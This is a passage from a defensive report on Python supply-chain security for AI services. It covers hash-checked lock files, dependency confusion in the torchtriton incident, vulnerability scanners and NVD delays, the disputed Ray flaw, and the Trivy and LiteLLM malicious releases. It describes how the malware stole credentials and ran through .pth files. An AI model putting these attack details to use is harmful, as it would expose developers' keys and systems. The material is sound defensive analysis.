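Ranges are the loosest method, but libraries need them because they have to share dependencies. In another example from PyPA, a coffee package needs version 2.4.2 or later of a water package, while a tea package needs exactly 2.3.1, so pip can't install both and stops with an error. If version 2.4.2 fixed a vulnerability, the tea package's exact pin would block the fix. Exact pins therefore suit an application, whose programmers can change them at any time, better than a library that other people will combine with other libraries.

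A hash-checked lock file works only if it covers every package. If a requirements file has a hash for even one package, pip by default requires a hash and an exact version for all of them, including transitive dependencies. PyPA explains that an attacker could otherwise put bad code in a package that had no hash. Version 26.2 of pip added an option to relax this rule, mainly for people who install some of their code from local folders. A company that uses this option has to make sure that every downloaded package still has a hash.

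The hash also has to come from the company's own file. PyPI supplies a hash with each download, and pip uses it to detect corrupted files. But an attacker who could replace a file on the server could also replace its hash, so PyPA doesn't count PyPI's hash as protection against tampering.

Python's installers long used different lock file formats. In *PEP 751*, Cannon (2024) proposed a common format, pylock.toml, which became a standard in March 2025. PyPA's *pylock.toml Specification* requires each wheel's entry to include at least one hash. The entry normally also gives the package's version and the file's address, and it can name the server where the locking tool found the package, which helps when generating an SBOM. The installer must choose from the files listed in the lock file, even if the server offers others.

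Pip 26.1 introduced installation from `pylock.toml` files as an experimental feature, according to PyPA's *Announcement* of the release. According to Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to install from a pylock.toml lockfile with pip*, pip may also install dependencies that the lock file doesn't list unless the user adds `--no-deps`, so a build pipeline should always use that option.

As with model weights, a matching hash does not show that a file is safe. A lock file written while a malicious release is the newest version will reproduce that release on every server. Locking also preserves bugs, so a service locked to redis 4.5.3 keeps that version's incomplete fix until someone updates the lock file. Because each update brings in new code, some teams add a cooldown, a rule that a version must have been public for a set time before they install it. Exact pins with hashes are still worth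 having, and Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* put them first in its advice after attackers published malicious versions of the gateway LiteLLM in March 2026.

### GPU builds and extra package indexes

Locking is harder in machine learning because one version of a package can have several builds. PyTorch needs different compiled code for different versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs, and for ROCm, AMD's equivalent. A wheel's filename includes the Python version, operating system and processor type, but traditionally nothing about the GPU. The packaging guide pypackaging-native explains that two wheels that differ only in CUDA version have the same filename, so a project can't upload both to PyPI under one package name.

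PyTorch's solution is to run its own package indexes, servers that an installer can search as it does PyPI. It has a separate index for each kind of accelerator and adds a label to the version number, such as 2.11.0+cu130 for CUDA 13.0. According to Astral's *Using uv with PyTorch*, a guide to the installer uv, installing PyTorch 2.11.0 from PyPI gives a build for CUDA 13.0 on Linux but one without GPU support on a Mac. A lock file from a programmer's laptop may therefore be wrong for the server. PyPA's *pip lock* guarantees a lock file only for the Python version and platform on which pip wrote it.

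Other projects use different workarounds, and *PEP 817* (Dekhtiar, Górny and colleagues, 2025) points out security problems with several of them. XGBoost, a machine-learning library, has a separate package called xgboost-cpu. Users learn to expect similar names elsewhere, so an attacker could register "numpy-cuda" and wait for people to try it. The maintainers of CuPy, a GPU version of the numerical library NumPy, have registered 55 names, most of which they have never used.

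FlashAttention, a library that speeds up the attention step in language models, has only a source package on PyPI. During installation, that package detects the hardware and downloads a suitable wheel from another server. A hash-checked lock file would verify the source package but not the wheel, which contains the code that runs on the GPU. To cover the wheel as well, an operator has to download it separately and record its hash in the lock file.

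*PEP 825* (Dekhtiar, Górny and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better solution. It adds a label for the GPU or other hardware to the wheel's filename, so that all builds can share one package name on one index. A lock file can then list every build with its hash, and the installer picks the one that suits the machine. The Python community has provisionally accepted the proposal, but the rules for detecting hardware are still to come. PyTorch has published such wheels for version 2.10, though many users still need a second index.

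When two indexes offer the same package, the installer has to choose between them. Astral's *Package indexes* compares how uv and pip do this. uv searches the indexes in order, with PyPI last by default, and stops at the first one that has the package. pip's behavior is closer to uv's "unsafe-best-match" option, which pools the versions from all the indexes and takes the best. Pip's approach allows an attack called dependency confusion, in which an attacker who learns the name of a company's private package publishes a package with the same name on PyPI, and the installer may choose the attacker's.

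### The torchtriton incident

In December 2022, dependency confusion affected PyTorch. Its nightly builds, which are daily test versions, depended on torchtriton, a package for generating fast GPU code. PyTorch distributed torchtriton through its own nightly index. An attacker uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name, and pip installed that one instead. The attacker did not have to break into PyTorch's servers or steal a maintainer's password.

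PyTorch (2022) attributed the substitution to PyPI taking precedence over other indexes. Astral's description differs slightly, in that pip gives no index priority and takes the best version it finds. Under either description, anyone could take over the dependency by registering its name.

Only people who used pip to install a PyTorch nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December were exposed. Stable releases were not affected. The harmful program ran only when other code imported the triton package, which PyTorch said did not happen by default, so some people who installed it may never have run it. When it ran, it collected environment variables, where programmers often keep API keys, as well as SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It sent this data out disguised as requests to look up internet addresses.

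The uploader later denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, according to *pytorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022), an entry in the security company Wiz's incident database. Victims could not check these claims, so it was prudent to replace every key on the machine.

PyTorch learned of the package on the afternoon of 30 December. It removed the nightly builds that depended on torchtriton and asked PyPI to delete the malicious version and transfer the name. It also renamed the dependency pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI so that nobody else could claim the new name. This protected only that name. Dekhtiar and colleagues report that PyTorch eventually copied all its dependencies to its own indexes. Users can now install PyTorch without letting pip search PyPI.

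The copies cause a problem for people who use uv with both PyTorch's index and PyPI. uv finds NumPy on PyTorch's index and stops looking, even if the project needs a newer version that only PyPI has. In *uv*, a personal guide to installing PyTorch, arampatzis tells readers to solve this by turning on "unsafe-best-match", which removes the protection against dependency confusion. Astral recommends a safer setting that uses PyTorch's index only for packages the programmer assigns to it.

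pip still has no such protection by default. Sarahan (2024), in *PEP 766*, proposed standard terms for how installers should rank indexes. A colleague had built a version of pip that behaved like uv, but in the *PEP 766* discussion both concluded that changing pip would be too disruptive.

### Which pins would have stopped torchtriton

A version range would not have stopped the fake torchtriton package. Pinning PyTorch's nightly build to an exact version would not have been enough either, because torchtriton was a transitive dependency and pip selected its source.

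A lock file written before 25 December that recorded only names and versions might have blocked the fake torchtriton. pip would have ignored the fake if its version number differed from the real package's, but an attacker can copy a version number. If the lock file had also recorded hashes, it would have blocked the fake whatever its version number, because the contents were different and pip would have reported an error instead of installing it.

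Nightly users were the least likely to benefit from either kind of lock file. They wanted the latest build, so they had to resolve dependencies again with every update. A lock file written on 27 December could have recorded the fake package's hash, and every later installation from that file would then have passed the hash check.

Controlling which index supplied torchtriton would have been the most direct protection. uv's default order would have done this if the user had listed PyTorch's index, even for someone installing PyTorch for the first time on 27 December. The setting that reserves an index for assigned packages needs more care, because if a programmer had assigned only torch to PyTorch's index, uv would have looked for torchtriton on PyPI and found the fake. Astral tells users of AMD GPUs to list the Triton packages as direct dependencies and assign them to PyTorch's index too.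 But choosing the right index does not help when an attacker publishes a malicious release through the real package's own account.

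## Automated vulnerability scanners

A lock file keeps a service on the same package versions, but people continue to find flaws in those versions. A vulnerability scanner therefore has to check the inventory against published advisories regularly. A version with no known flaws in March may have an advisory in April, as happened with PyTorch 2.5.1 in 2025.

### From bug report to advisory

PyTorch's `torch.load` function opens saved model files. Many of these files use pickle, the format behind the Llama Stack flaw, so opening a stranger's model could run the stranger's code. To load files they didn't trust, users relied on PyTorch's `weights_only` setting, which restricts loading to numbers and other simple data. A security researcher then found that a specially made file could run code despite the setting. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu,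 Hu et al., 2025) singles out this flaw because language-model projects often load other people's files.

PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0, released in January 2025, but the advisory did not come out until April. For about eleven weeks, users who had upgraded were protected from the flaw without knowing it, and scanners could not alert those still on older versions.

The flaw's identifier is CVE-2025-32434. GitHub issued it as a CVE Numbering Authority, one of the organisations that issue these identifiers. *Never Emitted* (2026) counted 543 such organisations in August 2026. They include software companies and national security agencies.

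The record then spreads to other databases. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs NVD, which copies each new CVE within about an hour, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). NIST's analysts then "enrich" the record by adding a severity score, the type of programming error and the products it affects. GitHub's Advisory Database covers open-source packages and identifies them by their registry names. OSV gathers records from GitHub and other databases into one format designed for automatic matching. Most scanners read NVD's copy of a CVE instead of the original, according to *Never Emitted*, so delays at NVD also affect scanner users who don't use NVD directly.

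### The matching rule

In its simplest form, a scanner works through the inventory like this:

```
for each component in the inventory:
    for each advisory with the same registry and package name:
        if the component's version is in an affected range:
            if this component has no alert for the flaw under any identifier:
                open an alert with the flaw and the first fixed version
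```

Suppose the inventory of a serving machine contains `pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1`. The advisory for CVE-2025-32434 covers every version of the PyPI package torch before 2.6.0, so the scanner finds a match. GitHub has its own identifier for the flaw, so the scanner also checks that it hasn't already opened an alert under that identifier. The alert-ranking system described in *CAPE* (2026) merges records from NVD, GitHub and OSV when they share a package, version and CVE. If there is no duplicate, the scanner opens an alert that recommends version 2.6.0 or later. A ticketing system can then use the inventory to add the affected machines and the team that runs them.

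The version test needs more care than it seems to.

| Installed version | Is it in the range? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5.1 | Yes | It comes before 2.6.0 |
| 2.5.1+cu124 | Yes | The label gives the CUDA version and doesn't change the release |
| 2.6.0rc1 | Depends on the scanner | It is a trial version of 2.6.0 |
| 2.6.0 | No | It is the first fixed version |
| 2.10.0 | No | Ten is greater than six |

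A scanner that compared versions as plain text would put 2.10.0 before 2.6.0 and raise a false alarm. Some records give the affected range as "2.5.1 and earlier" instead of "before 2.6.0", which covers the same stable releases. But Python's ordering rules put 2.5.1+cu124 after 2.5.1, so a scanner that doesn't remove the CUDA label would miss a vulnerable GPU build. Scanners have no agreed way to handle pre-release versions. Mandl, Mandl and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems*, note that some scanners include them in a range and others ignore them unless the advisory lists them.

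Scanners can also miss vulnerabilities because of inconsistent package names. NVD identifies products with Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), which records a vendor, a product and a version. CPE lists PyTorch as the product "pytorch" from the vendor "linuxfoundation", but its package on PyPI is "torch". A scanner that relies on NVD needs a table to match these names, and the table may be wrong or incomplete for obscure packages. Some scanners can't read CPE names. *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (2025) argues that such a scanner should warn the user that it didn't check the component. Otherwise the user sees a clean result for a package that the scanner skipped.

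The matching rule also misses anything the inventory omits, and it can miss an internal fork whose name or version number no longer matches the advisory.

### How much NVD still enriches

Until 2024, NIST's analysts roughly kept up with new CVEs. Their contract lapsed that February, and enrichment almost stopped. NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September, which would have required enriching about 6,200 CVEs a month. The Office of Inspector General found that NIST had never enriched more than 5,000 in a month. The backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025, even though NIST enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, more than in any previous year.

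On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every flaw in the NVD. According to SecurityWeek (2026), it now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and to flaws in software that federal agencies use or that the government classes as critical. The NVD still lists the others, but NIST marks them as not scheduled for enrichment. NIST (2026) acknowledged that these rules might miss some high-impact flaws, and invited users to request enrichment by email. It also stopped routinely calculating its own severity score when the organisation that issued the CVE had already supplied one.

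Bos (2026), in *Two Months In*, counted the results for the 13,441 CVEs published between 15 April and 15 June.

| Stage | CVEs | Share of all published |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 13,441 | 100% |
| Selected by NIST for enrichment | 8,342 | 62% |
| Analysed by NIST | 6,759 | 50% |
| Given a severity score by NIST | 2,645 | 20% |

About half of new CVEs therefore received an analysis during those two months. Bos works for a company that sells enrichment, and some of the most recent CVEs were still awaiting analysis. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) shows how much coverage can improve with time. It examined flaws disclosed by companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities with its Claude Mythos model. Of the flaws published after the programme expanded in June, 71% had product data in NVD on 10 September, and 93% had it by 28 October.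 But those companies include Microsoft and Apple, whose products are much more likely than a small Python library to meet NIST's criteria.

The number of new CVEs is also growing quickly. In May the inspector general expected the total for 2026 to pass 60,000. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that it had passed 100,000 by mid-November. AI tools that find flaws account for part of the increase. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in June, roughly three and a half times the monthly record before Claude Mythos. In August NIST asked the public how to modernise NVD, and its request described periodic scanning and manual repairs as increasingly inadequate, according to the summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026).

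Gaps in NVD data are a bigger worry for drivers, network equipment and commercial databases than for Python packages. GitHub and OSV supply the package names and version ranges that a scanner needs for Python packages, but scanners usually identify the other products by their CPE names. The organisations that issue CVEs provide severity scores for about 89% of new ones but CPE names for only about 16%, according to figures quoted in Minimus' *What NIST's NVD Changes Mean for Vulnerability Management*. An AI operator should therefore find out which databases its scanner reads and which parts of its systems depend on NVD alone.

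### How accurate scanners are

In March 2026 Mandl and colleagues tested five scanners and advisory services on 1,000 cases in which OSV listed a known flaw in a particular version of a package. A quarter of the cases came from PyPI, with these results:

| Tool | Known flaws found, out of 250 | Share of its reports that were in OSV |
|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 237 (95%) | 67% |
| Trivy | 234 (94%) | 72% |
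| GitHub Advisory Database | 215 (86%) | 40% |
| Sonatype OSS Index | 195 (78%) | 53% |
| OWASP Dependency-Track | 172 (69%) | 66% |

The results varied widely between languages. Dependency-Track found every flaw in the Java packages but missed almost a third of those in the Python packages. OSS Index found 82% of the flaws in Microsoft .NET packages but only 32% of those in JavaScript packages. A company that chose a scanner for its reputation with Java could therefore miss many flaws in a Python serving engine, so it should test the scanner on the languages it uses.

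The right-hand column covers reports that were not in OSV. These may be wrong or may describe genuine flaws that OSV had not yet recorded, so the column does not measure false alarms. The test also favours scanners that draw on OSV's data, such as Trivy, because it treated OSV's records as the correct answers. Mandl and colleagues gave every tool the exact package names and versions. In practice, a scanner starts from an inventory that may be missing a third or more of the packages, so its overall performance will be worse than the table indicates.

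Like an SBOM generator, a scanner in the build pipeline can also add risk of its own. Attackers compromised Trivy itself in March 2026.

### Severity, exploitation and reachability

A correct match shows that a machine contains a version with a known flaw, but not that anyone could use the flaw against that machine. Security teams can narrow the list of matches in several ways, each of which checks something different.

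| Signal | Question | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How much harm could the flaw do, and how easily? | The CVE's issuer or NVD | Says nothing about whether attackers are interested |
| EPSS | How likely is exploitation in the next 30 days? | A statistical model, updated daily | Covers the whole internet, not one company |
| KEV | Has anyone exploited it? | A catalogue kept by CISA | Omits attacks that nobody has noticed or reported |
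| Reachability | Can this application run the vulnerable code? | An analysis of the application | Can miss indirect calls |
| VEX | Has someone judged this product to be affected? | The product's maker or the operator | Depends on the quality of that judgement |

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) combines eight ratings into a score from 0 to 10. Five cover the attack, such as whether it works over a network, requires an account, or depends on a user doing something first. The other three cover the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) notes that people at NVD have traditionally assigned these ratings by hand.

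People often disagree about severity scores. When evaluators at the Office of Inspector General scored the same flaws independently, their scores were consistent only 12% of the time. NIST replied that its own analysts train for several months and that it double-checks every score. But experienced organisations also differ. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares four ratings of CVE-2019-5736, a flaw in software for running containers. Red Hat and SUSE judged the attack difficult, while NVD and Canonical judged it easy. Only SUSE thought the attacker would need an account on the machine. Such differences are becoming less common. Before 2025, 48% of the organisations that issue CVEs typically differed from NVD on at least one rating, and afterwards 16% did.

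Even an accurate CVSS score is a poor predictor of whether attackers will exploit a vulnerability. Heaton (2026), in *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone*, analysed 400,837 public vulnerabilities. Of the 54,012 with scores of 9.0 or more, only 626, or 1.2%, appeared on a list of flaws with confirmed exploitation. A team that looked only at high scores would also miss some exploited flaws, since 188 of the 1,733 on that list scored below 7.0. Both figures are probably underestimates, because some attacks are never confirmed and Heaton used current scores, which tend to rise after publication.

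The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that a flaw will be exploited within 30 days, and its ranking can differ from that of CVSS. In a scan of the AI agent OpenClaw, *CAPE* reports one flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 and an EPSS estimate higher than those of about 66% of other flaws. A flaw in the web-development tool vite had a lower CVSS score of 8.2, but its EPSS estimate was higher than those of 80% of other flaws. That estimate was still only 2.3%. A high percentile can correspond to a low probability because attackers ignore most flaws.

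CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) is stronger evidence, and US federal civilian agencies generally have two weeks to repair anything on it. But it lists vulnerabilities only after they have been exploited, which is too late for the first victims. NIST has also sometimes been slow to enrich these entries in the NVD. The inspector general's office reviewed 226 entries and found that NIST took more than one working day to enrich 34% of them.

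Whether an attacker can reach a vulnerability depends on the application. Suppose two services both run PyTorch 2.5.1. One loads only the company's own models, from safetensors files, a format that can hold numbers but not code. The other lets customers upload models and opens them with `torch.load`. A scanner reports the same vulnerability in both, but only the second service gives an attacker an obvious way to exploit it. An engineer would still have to check that no library inside the first service calls `torch.load` on a downloaded file. Later versions of Hugging Face's transformers library reduce this risk by refusing to use `torch.load` with PyTorch versions before 2.6.

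Once the engineer has checked, the company can record the result as a VEX statement, so that nobody has to repeat the check after the next scan. The statement gives the product, the CVE and one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed, or under investigation. For the first service, the status would be "not affected", with a reason such as "the vulnerable code is not in the execution path". If a programmer adds an upload feature the following month, the statement becomes false, so the company should tie each statement to a particular build.

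### Sorting 400 alerts

Suppose a scanner opens 400 alerts across a company's AI services, and 20 of them are for flaws an attacker could exploit in those services. The company runs a reachability tool, which keeps 18 of those 20 alerts and 76 of the other 380.

| Alerts | Matter | Don't matter | Total | Share that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 20 | 380 | 400 | 5% |
| Kept | 18 | 76 | 94 | 19% |
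| Removed | 2 | 304 | 306 | 0.7% |

If an engineer spends half an hour on each alert, the filter reduces the work from 200 hours to 47. The share of alerts that matter, known as precision, rises from 5% to 19%. However, the company misses two real problems among the 306 alerts it ignores.

Whether the filter helps depends on how many alerts the company would have read without it. A team with 50 hours to spare could read only 100 of the original 400 alerts and, taking them in random order, would find about five of the 20 real problems. With the filter it finds 18. A team that could have read all 400 is worse off with the filter, because it saves time but misses two real problems.

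The company can recover some of the loss by checking a few of the removed alerts. It might pick those in the KEV catalogue and those on machines that face the internet or hold important keys. If 12 of the 306 removed alerts qualify and one is a real problem, the team reads 106 alerts in total, which takes 53 hours, and finds 19 of the 20 real problems.

Actual tools may do less well than this example. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, the study that tested inventory tools on lock files, also examined scanners that used those accurate inventories. It classed 97.5% of their alerts as false positives, mainly because the applications could not reach the vulnerable code. Analyzing which functions call which others removed 63.3% of these false positives, compared with 80% in the example. At the study's rates, 1,000 alerts would contain 25 real problems. If the analysis kept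 all 25, it would leave 383 alerts, and precision would rise from 2.5% to about 6.5%.

Python makes reachability analysis difficult. A program can choose a function by name while it is running, for example to load a plugin named in a user's settings file. A tool that analyzes only the source code may miss the connection and remove an alert that matters. Machine-learning packages also pass much of their work to compiled code, which a Python-only tool cannot analyze. It is therefore safer to use reachability to decide which alerts to read first than to delete alerts for code that appears unreachable.

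### A study of 52 language-model repositories

Liu and colleagues studied how the developers of 52 open-source language models handled known flaws. They collected 482 package names from the import statements in the models' code, including 94 packages that come with Python. They looked up each package in Snyk's vulnerability database and found 890 vulnerabilities.

An import statement doesn't specify a package's version, so the 890 vulnerabilities are those recorded in any version of the imported packages, whether or not a model ever used that version. TensorFlow (a framework similar to PyTorch), Django (for building websites) and Ansible (for configuring servers) account for 632 of them. TensorFlow alone accounts for 200 of the 239 disclosed in 2021. The total therefore reflects the history of a few large projects more than the condition of a typical language model. Import names can also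 differ from package names. For example, programmers install PyYAML but import it as `yaml`.

Configuration files are better evidence because they often specify versions. Among the repositories that had such files, 75.8% allowed at least one version with a known flaw. The files for StarCoder, a model for writing code, pinned vulnerable versions of both transformers and the progress-bar package tqdm. Across all the repositories, 19.8% of exact pins and 28.5% of version ranges included a vulnerable version. A range counted as vulnerable if any version in it was, although pip would normally choose the newest version in the range, which might be safe.

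The total behind the 75.8% figure is also inconsistent. The paper calculates the figure as 25 of 33 repositories, but elsewhere it counts only 30 repositories with configuration files, which would make the share 83%. The share is high either way, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

The median vulnerability had existed for 56.2 months before anyone disclosed it, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. However, the researchers dated each flaw from the first version that Snyk listed as affected. Advisories often list every version before the fix because nobody has tested the old ones, which would make some flaws look older than they are. Many flaws may also never get an advisory. Nguyen and colleagues found that developers' own reports of security issues in AI projects were growing far faster than the number of CVEs.

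Only nine of the 52 repositories had accepted a code change related to a vulnerability. Of the 100 such changes that the researchers confirmed, 79 updated a dependency. Half of the updates came within 11 days of the fixed version's release, though the slowest took 502 days. The projects with the most changes were also the most popular, so a few active teams probably account for the quick response.

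Liu and colleagues took most of these repositories from a review of academic papers, and most are not running services. Their average creation date was 2021. Some probably exist only so that other scientists can repeat an experiment, and their developers may have had no reason to update them. The researchers also didn't check whether the models' code could reach the flaws. But the study does show that someone who copies an old research repository into a product is likely to copy vulnerable version requirements with it. Scanning the repository before using it would catch most of these requirements.

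### Ray and the disputed vulnerability

All the signals so far depend on people agreeing that a flaw exists, which they didn't in the case of Ray. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs over many machines, and AI companies use it to train and serve models. A user sends a program to Ray's job interface, and Ray runs it on the cluster. In 2023 security researchers reported that the interface didn't require a password or any other proof of identity, so anyone who could connect to it could run code. The report received the identifier CVE-2023-48022 and a CVSS score of 9.8.

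Anyscale, the company that leads Ray's development, fixed several other flaws reported at the same time but disputed this one. Ray is designed to run code that users send, and according to its documentation, operators should keep clusters inside a strictly controlled network. Anyscale therefore considered the missing password a design decision and exposing a cluster to the internet a configuration mistake by the operator. The CVE record included a note that the vendor disputed it.

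In March 2024 Oligo Security, the company that traced the copied pickle flaw, reported that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray clusters since at least September 2023. The attackers had installed cryptocurrency miners and gained access to passwords, cloud keys and tokens for services such as OpenAI and Slack. Oligo, which called the campaign ShadowRay, said many scanners had not reported the flaw because of the dispute, so some victims did not know they were at risk.

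Anyscale's position is a reasonable description of the software. Many tools for running clusters trust everyone on the local network, and correcting a line of code would not have solved the problem. But an operator needs to know that a service accepts commands from strangers, whoever is to blame. Hiding the alert settled the argument about responsibility in Anyscale's favour and left the operator without a warning. A scanner could have shown the alert and clearly marked it as disputed.

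Version matching would have worked poorly for CVE-2023-48022 even if the vulnerability had not been disputed. The CVE description named only Ray versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, although other releases also lacked authentication, so a scanner that followed it literally would have passed version 2.7.0. An alert could not have recommended an upgrade because no fixed version existed. A reachability tool would not have helped much either, because the vulnerable code was one of Ray's main features. The risk depended mainly on whether outsiders could connect to the cluster, which is determined by firewalls and cloud settings that a dependency inventory doesn't record.

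Anyscale responded to ShadowRay with a tool that tests whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet. The attacks continued, and in November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign in which attackers used the clusters they had taken over to find and infect others. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of its first report.

That month Ray 2.52.0 added token authentication, which makes users present a secret before they can run anything. It also fixed another flaw, CVE-2025-62593, which let a malicious web page send commands through certain browsers to Ray on a developer's own computer. That attack worked without any port open to the internet, which weakened the case for relying on network isolation alone. At first, operators had to switch token authentication on themselves. A scanner that finds version 2.52.0 in an inventory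 can't detect whether they did, but an engineer can check by trying to submit a harmless job from outside the network.

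## Malicious releases and the LiteLLM compromises

Ray's operators had a public record to consult, but a newly published malicious release has none yet, so a scanner that matches versions with advisories reports nothing. Two malicious versions of the gateway LiteLLM appeared on PyPI on the morning of 24 March 2026, and the registry had deleted them by 16:00 UTC. Schaumann (2026) sent the advisory to a public security mailing list the next day, under the title *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*.

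Defenders usually have some time to fix an accidental flaw before an attacker learns about it and finds a way to use it, but they have almost no time to respond to a malicious release. Uninstalling the release doesn't protect the keys it has already sent to the attacker. The company has to rotate every key the machine could read, which means cancelling it and issuing a new one, and find out whether anyone misused the old keys before they were cancelled.

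The advisory is still useful afterwards because it tells a company which versions to search for, but the search has to include past installations. Build pipelines often run each job on a temporary machine and delete the machine minutes later, so an inventory of today's servers would omit one that installed LiteLLM on the morning of 24 March. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) includes user-contributed scripts that search old GitHub and GitLab job logs for the two versions.

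### Scanners that examine the package itself

Some scanners inspect a package's contents instead of looking up its version. They unpack each new release and search for suspicious code, such as code disguised as a long string of random characters or instructions to read the folder that holds SSH keys. Some also install the package on an isolated machine and record which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. Neither method needs an advisory, so these scanners can flag a malicious release within minutes.

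Both attacks on LiteLLM used a Python feature that such a scanner can look for. At startup, Python reads any `.pth` file among the installed packages. These files mainly tell Python where to find other packages, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import". In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) found a `.pth` file in the malicious October release, along with `sitecustomize.py`, which Python also runs at every start. Singh's company, SafeDep, sells tools that block malicious packages before installation.

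A `.pth` file is weak evidence by itself. Setuptools, a common packaging tool, installs one that runs code for a legitimate reason, so a scanner that blocked every `.pth` file would stop a lot of ordinary work. A change between versions is a better clue. LiteLLM audited twenty earlier releases and found none with the start-up file that appeared in version 1.82.8, and a gateway has no obvious need for one. But attackers can test their code against public scanners before releasing it, or compile it to make it harder to read, as they did in October.

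People create 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day, and according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the registry relies partly on outside researchers to scan packages and report malicious ones. Reports from trusted researchers can trigger an automatic quarantine, which stops further downloads. In March, this process stopped downloads of a malicious release of telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services, after it had been available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. A company that wants protection before a quarantine has to scan new versions itself before installing them.

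### The Trivy compromise

The March attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, the vulnerability scanner and SBOM generator. On 19 March a group called TeamPCP used aqua-bot, an account Trivy's developers had set up for automated tasks, to publish a malicious Trivy 0.69.4. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the group distributed it through GitHub's release page and Docker registries, which store container images. It also altered 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, an add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build pipelines.

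A Git tag is a label that a project's owner can move from one piece of code to another. A pipeline that pinned trivy-action to the tag of an old, trusted version could therefore have received the attackers' code. PyPI advises projects to pin to a commit hash instead, which always identifies the same code.

Trivy often runs in the same environment as companies' publishing keys. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces TeamPCP's campaign from Trivy to npm packages, then to Checkmarx KICS, another security scanner, and finally to LiteLLM and telnyx. Akamai (2026) reports that the group appears to have used credentials stolen in earlier attacks to carry out later ones.

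In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer describe three weaknesses that let the attack reach their company (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). Every step of the build pipeline shared one environment, that environment held permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI and Docker registries, and the pipeline ran Trivy without pinning its version. A malicious copy of Trivy could therefore read the publishing credentials, even though it did not need them to scan the code.

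Accounts differ on how Trivy reached the pipeline. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* begins with the altered tags of trivy-action, an add-on for GitHub's pipelines. But Dholakia and Jaff write that everything ran on CircleCI, a different build service. Their account of their own pipeline is more likely to be right, because a CircleCI job would normally download the Trivy program directly, and TeamPCP had also compromised that download. A team that pins trivy-action should also check whether any of its jobs download Trivy separately.

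### LiteLLM on 24 March

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. This bypassed the company's pipeline, so GitHub had no matching releases. The malware collected cloud credentials, SSH keys, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and environment variables. It encrypted them and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

In version 1.82.7, the harmful code was in the file that runs the gateway. FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* explains that anyone who used LiteLLM's client library without the gateway was safe from that version. Version 1.82.8 added the `.pth` file, so the malware ran whenever any Python program started, including pip.

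McMahon, who discovered the attack and works at the research company FutureSearch, had not chosen to install LiteLLM. McMahon was using Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, and Cursor started an MCP server, a small program that gives an assistant access to outside tools. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* reports that the server pulled in LiteLLM as an unpinned transitive dependency. McMahon's laptop received version 1.82.8 at 10:58, six minutes after its release.

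The malware was discovered because of a mistake in its code. The `.pth` file started a new Python process, which read the same file and started another. By 11:09 there were about 11,000 processes, and the laptop had frozen and McMahon had to force it to restart, according to FutureSearch (2026). The restart also interrupted the malware while it was installing a program that would have kept it on the machine. McMahon investigated with the AI coding tool Claude Code, then reported the package to PyPI and LiteLLM. Without the mistake, the discovery might have taken much longer.

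Many other projects could have brought in LiteLLM the same way. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 PyPI packages that depended on it, and 2,054 of them (88%) allowed the malicious versions. Most set no version limit, as is common for libraries, so developers of applications that used them had to block the new versions with a lock file.

LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because its build used pinned dependencies and didn't install the malicious packages from PyPI. A company that built its own image that morning with an unpinned `pip install litellm` did not have this protection. Luck may also have helped. Trivy had access to credentials for publishing Docker images, and pinned dependencies would not have stopped an attacker from using stolen credentials to upload a malicious image.

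### How long the packages were available

| Source | Time on PyPI | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 47,000 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

PyPI's figures are probably the most reliable, because it runs the registry and carried out the quarantine. It received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the packages 1 hour and 12 minutes after that. If the upload was at 10:39, the first report came at about 11:58 and the quarantine at about 13:11. Under the two shorter estimates, PyPI would have quarantined the packages before anyone had reported them.

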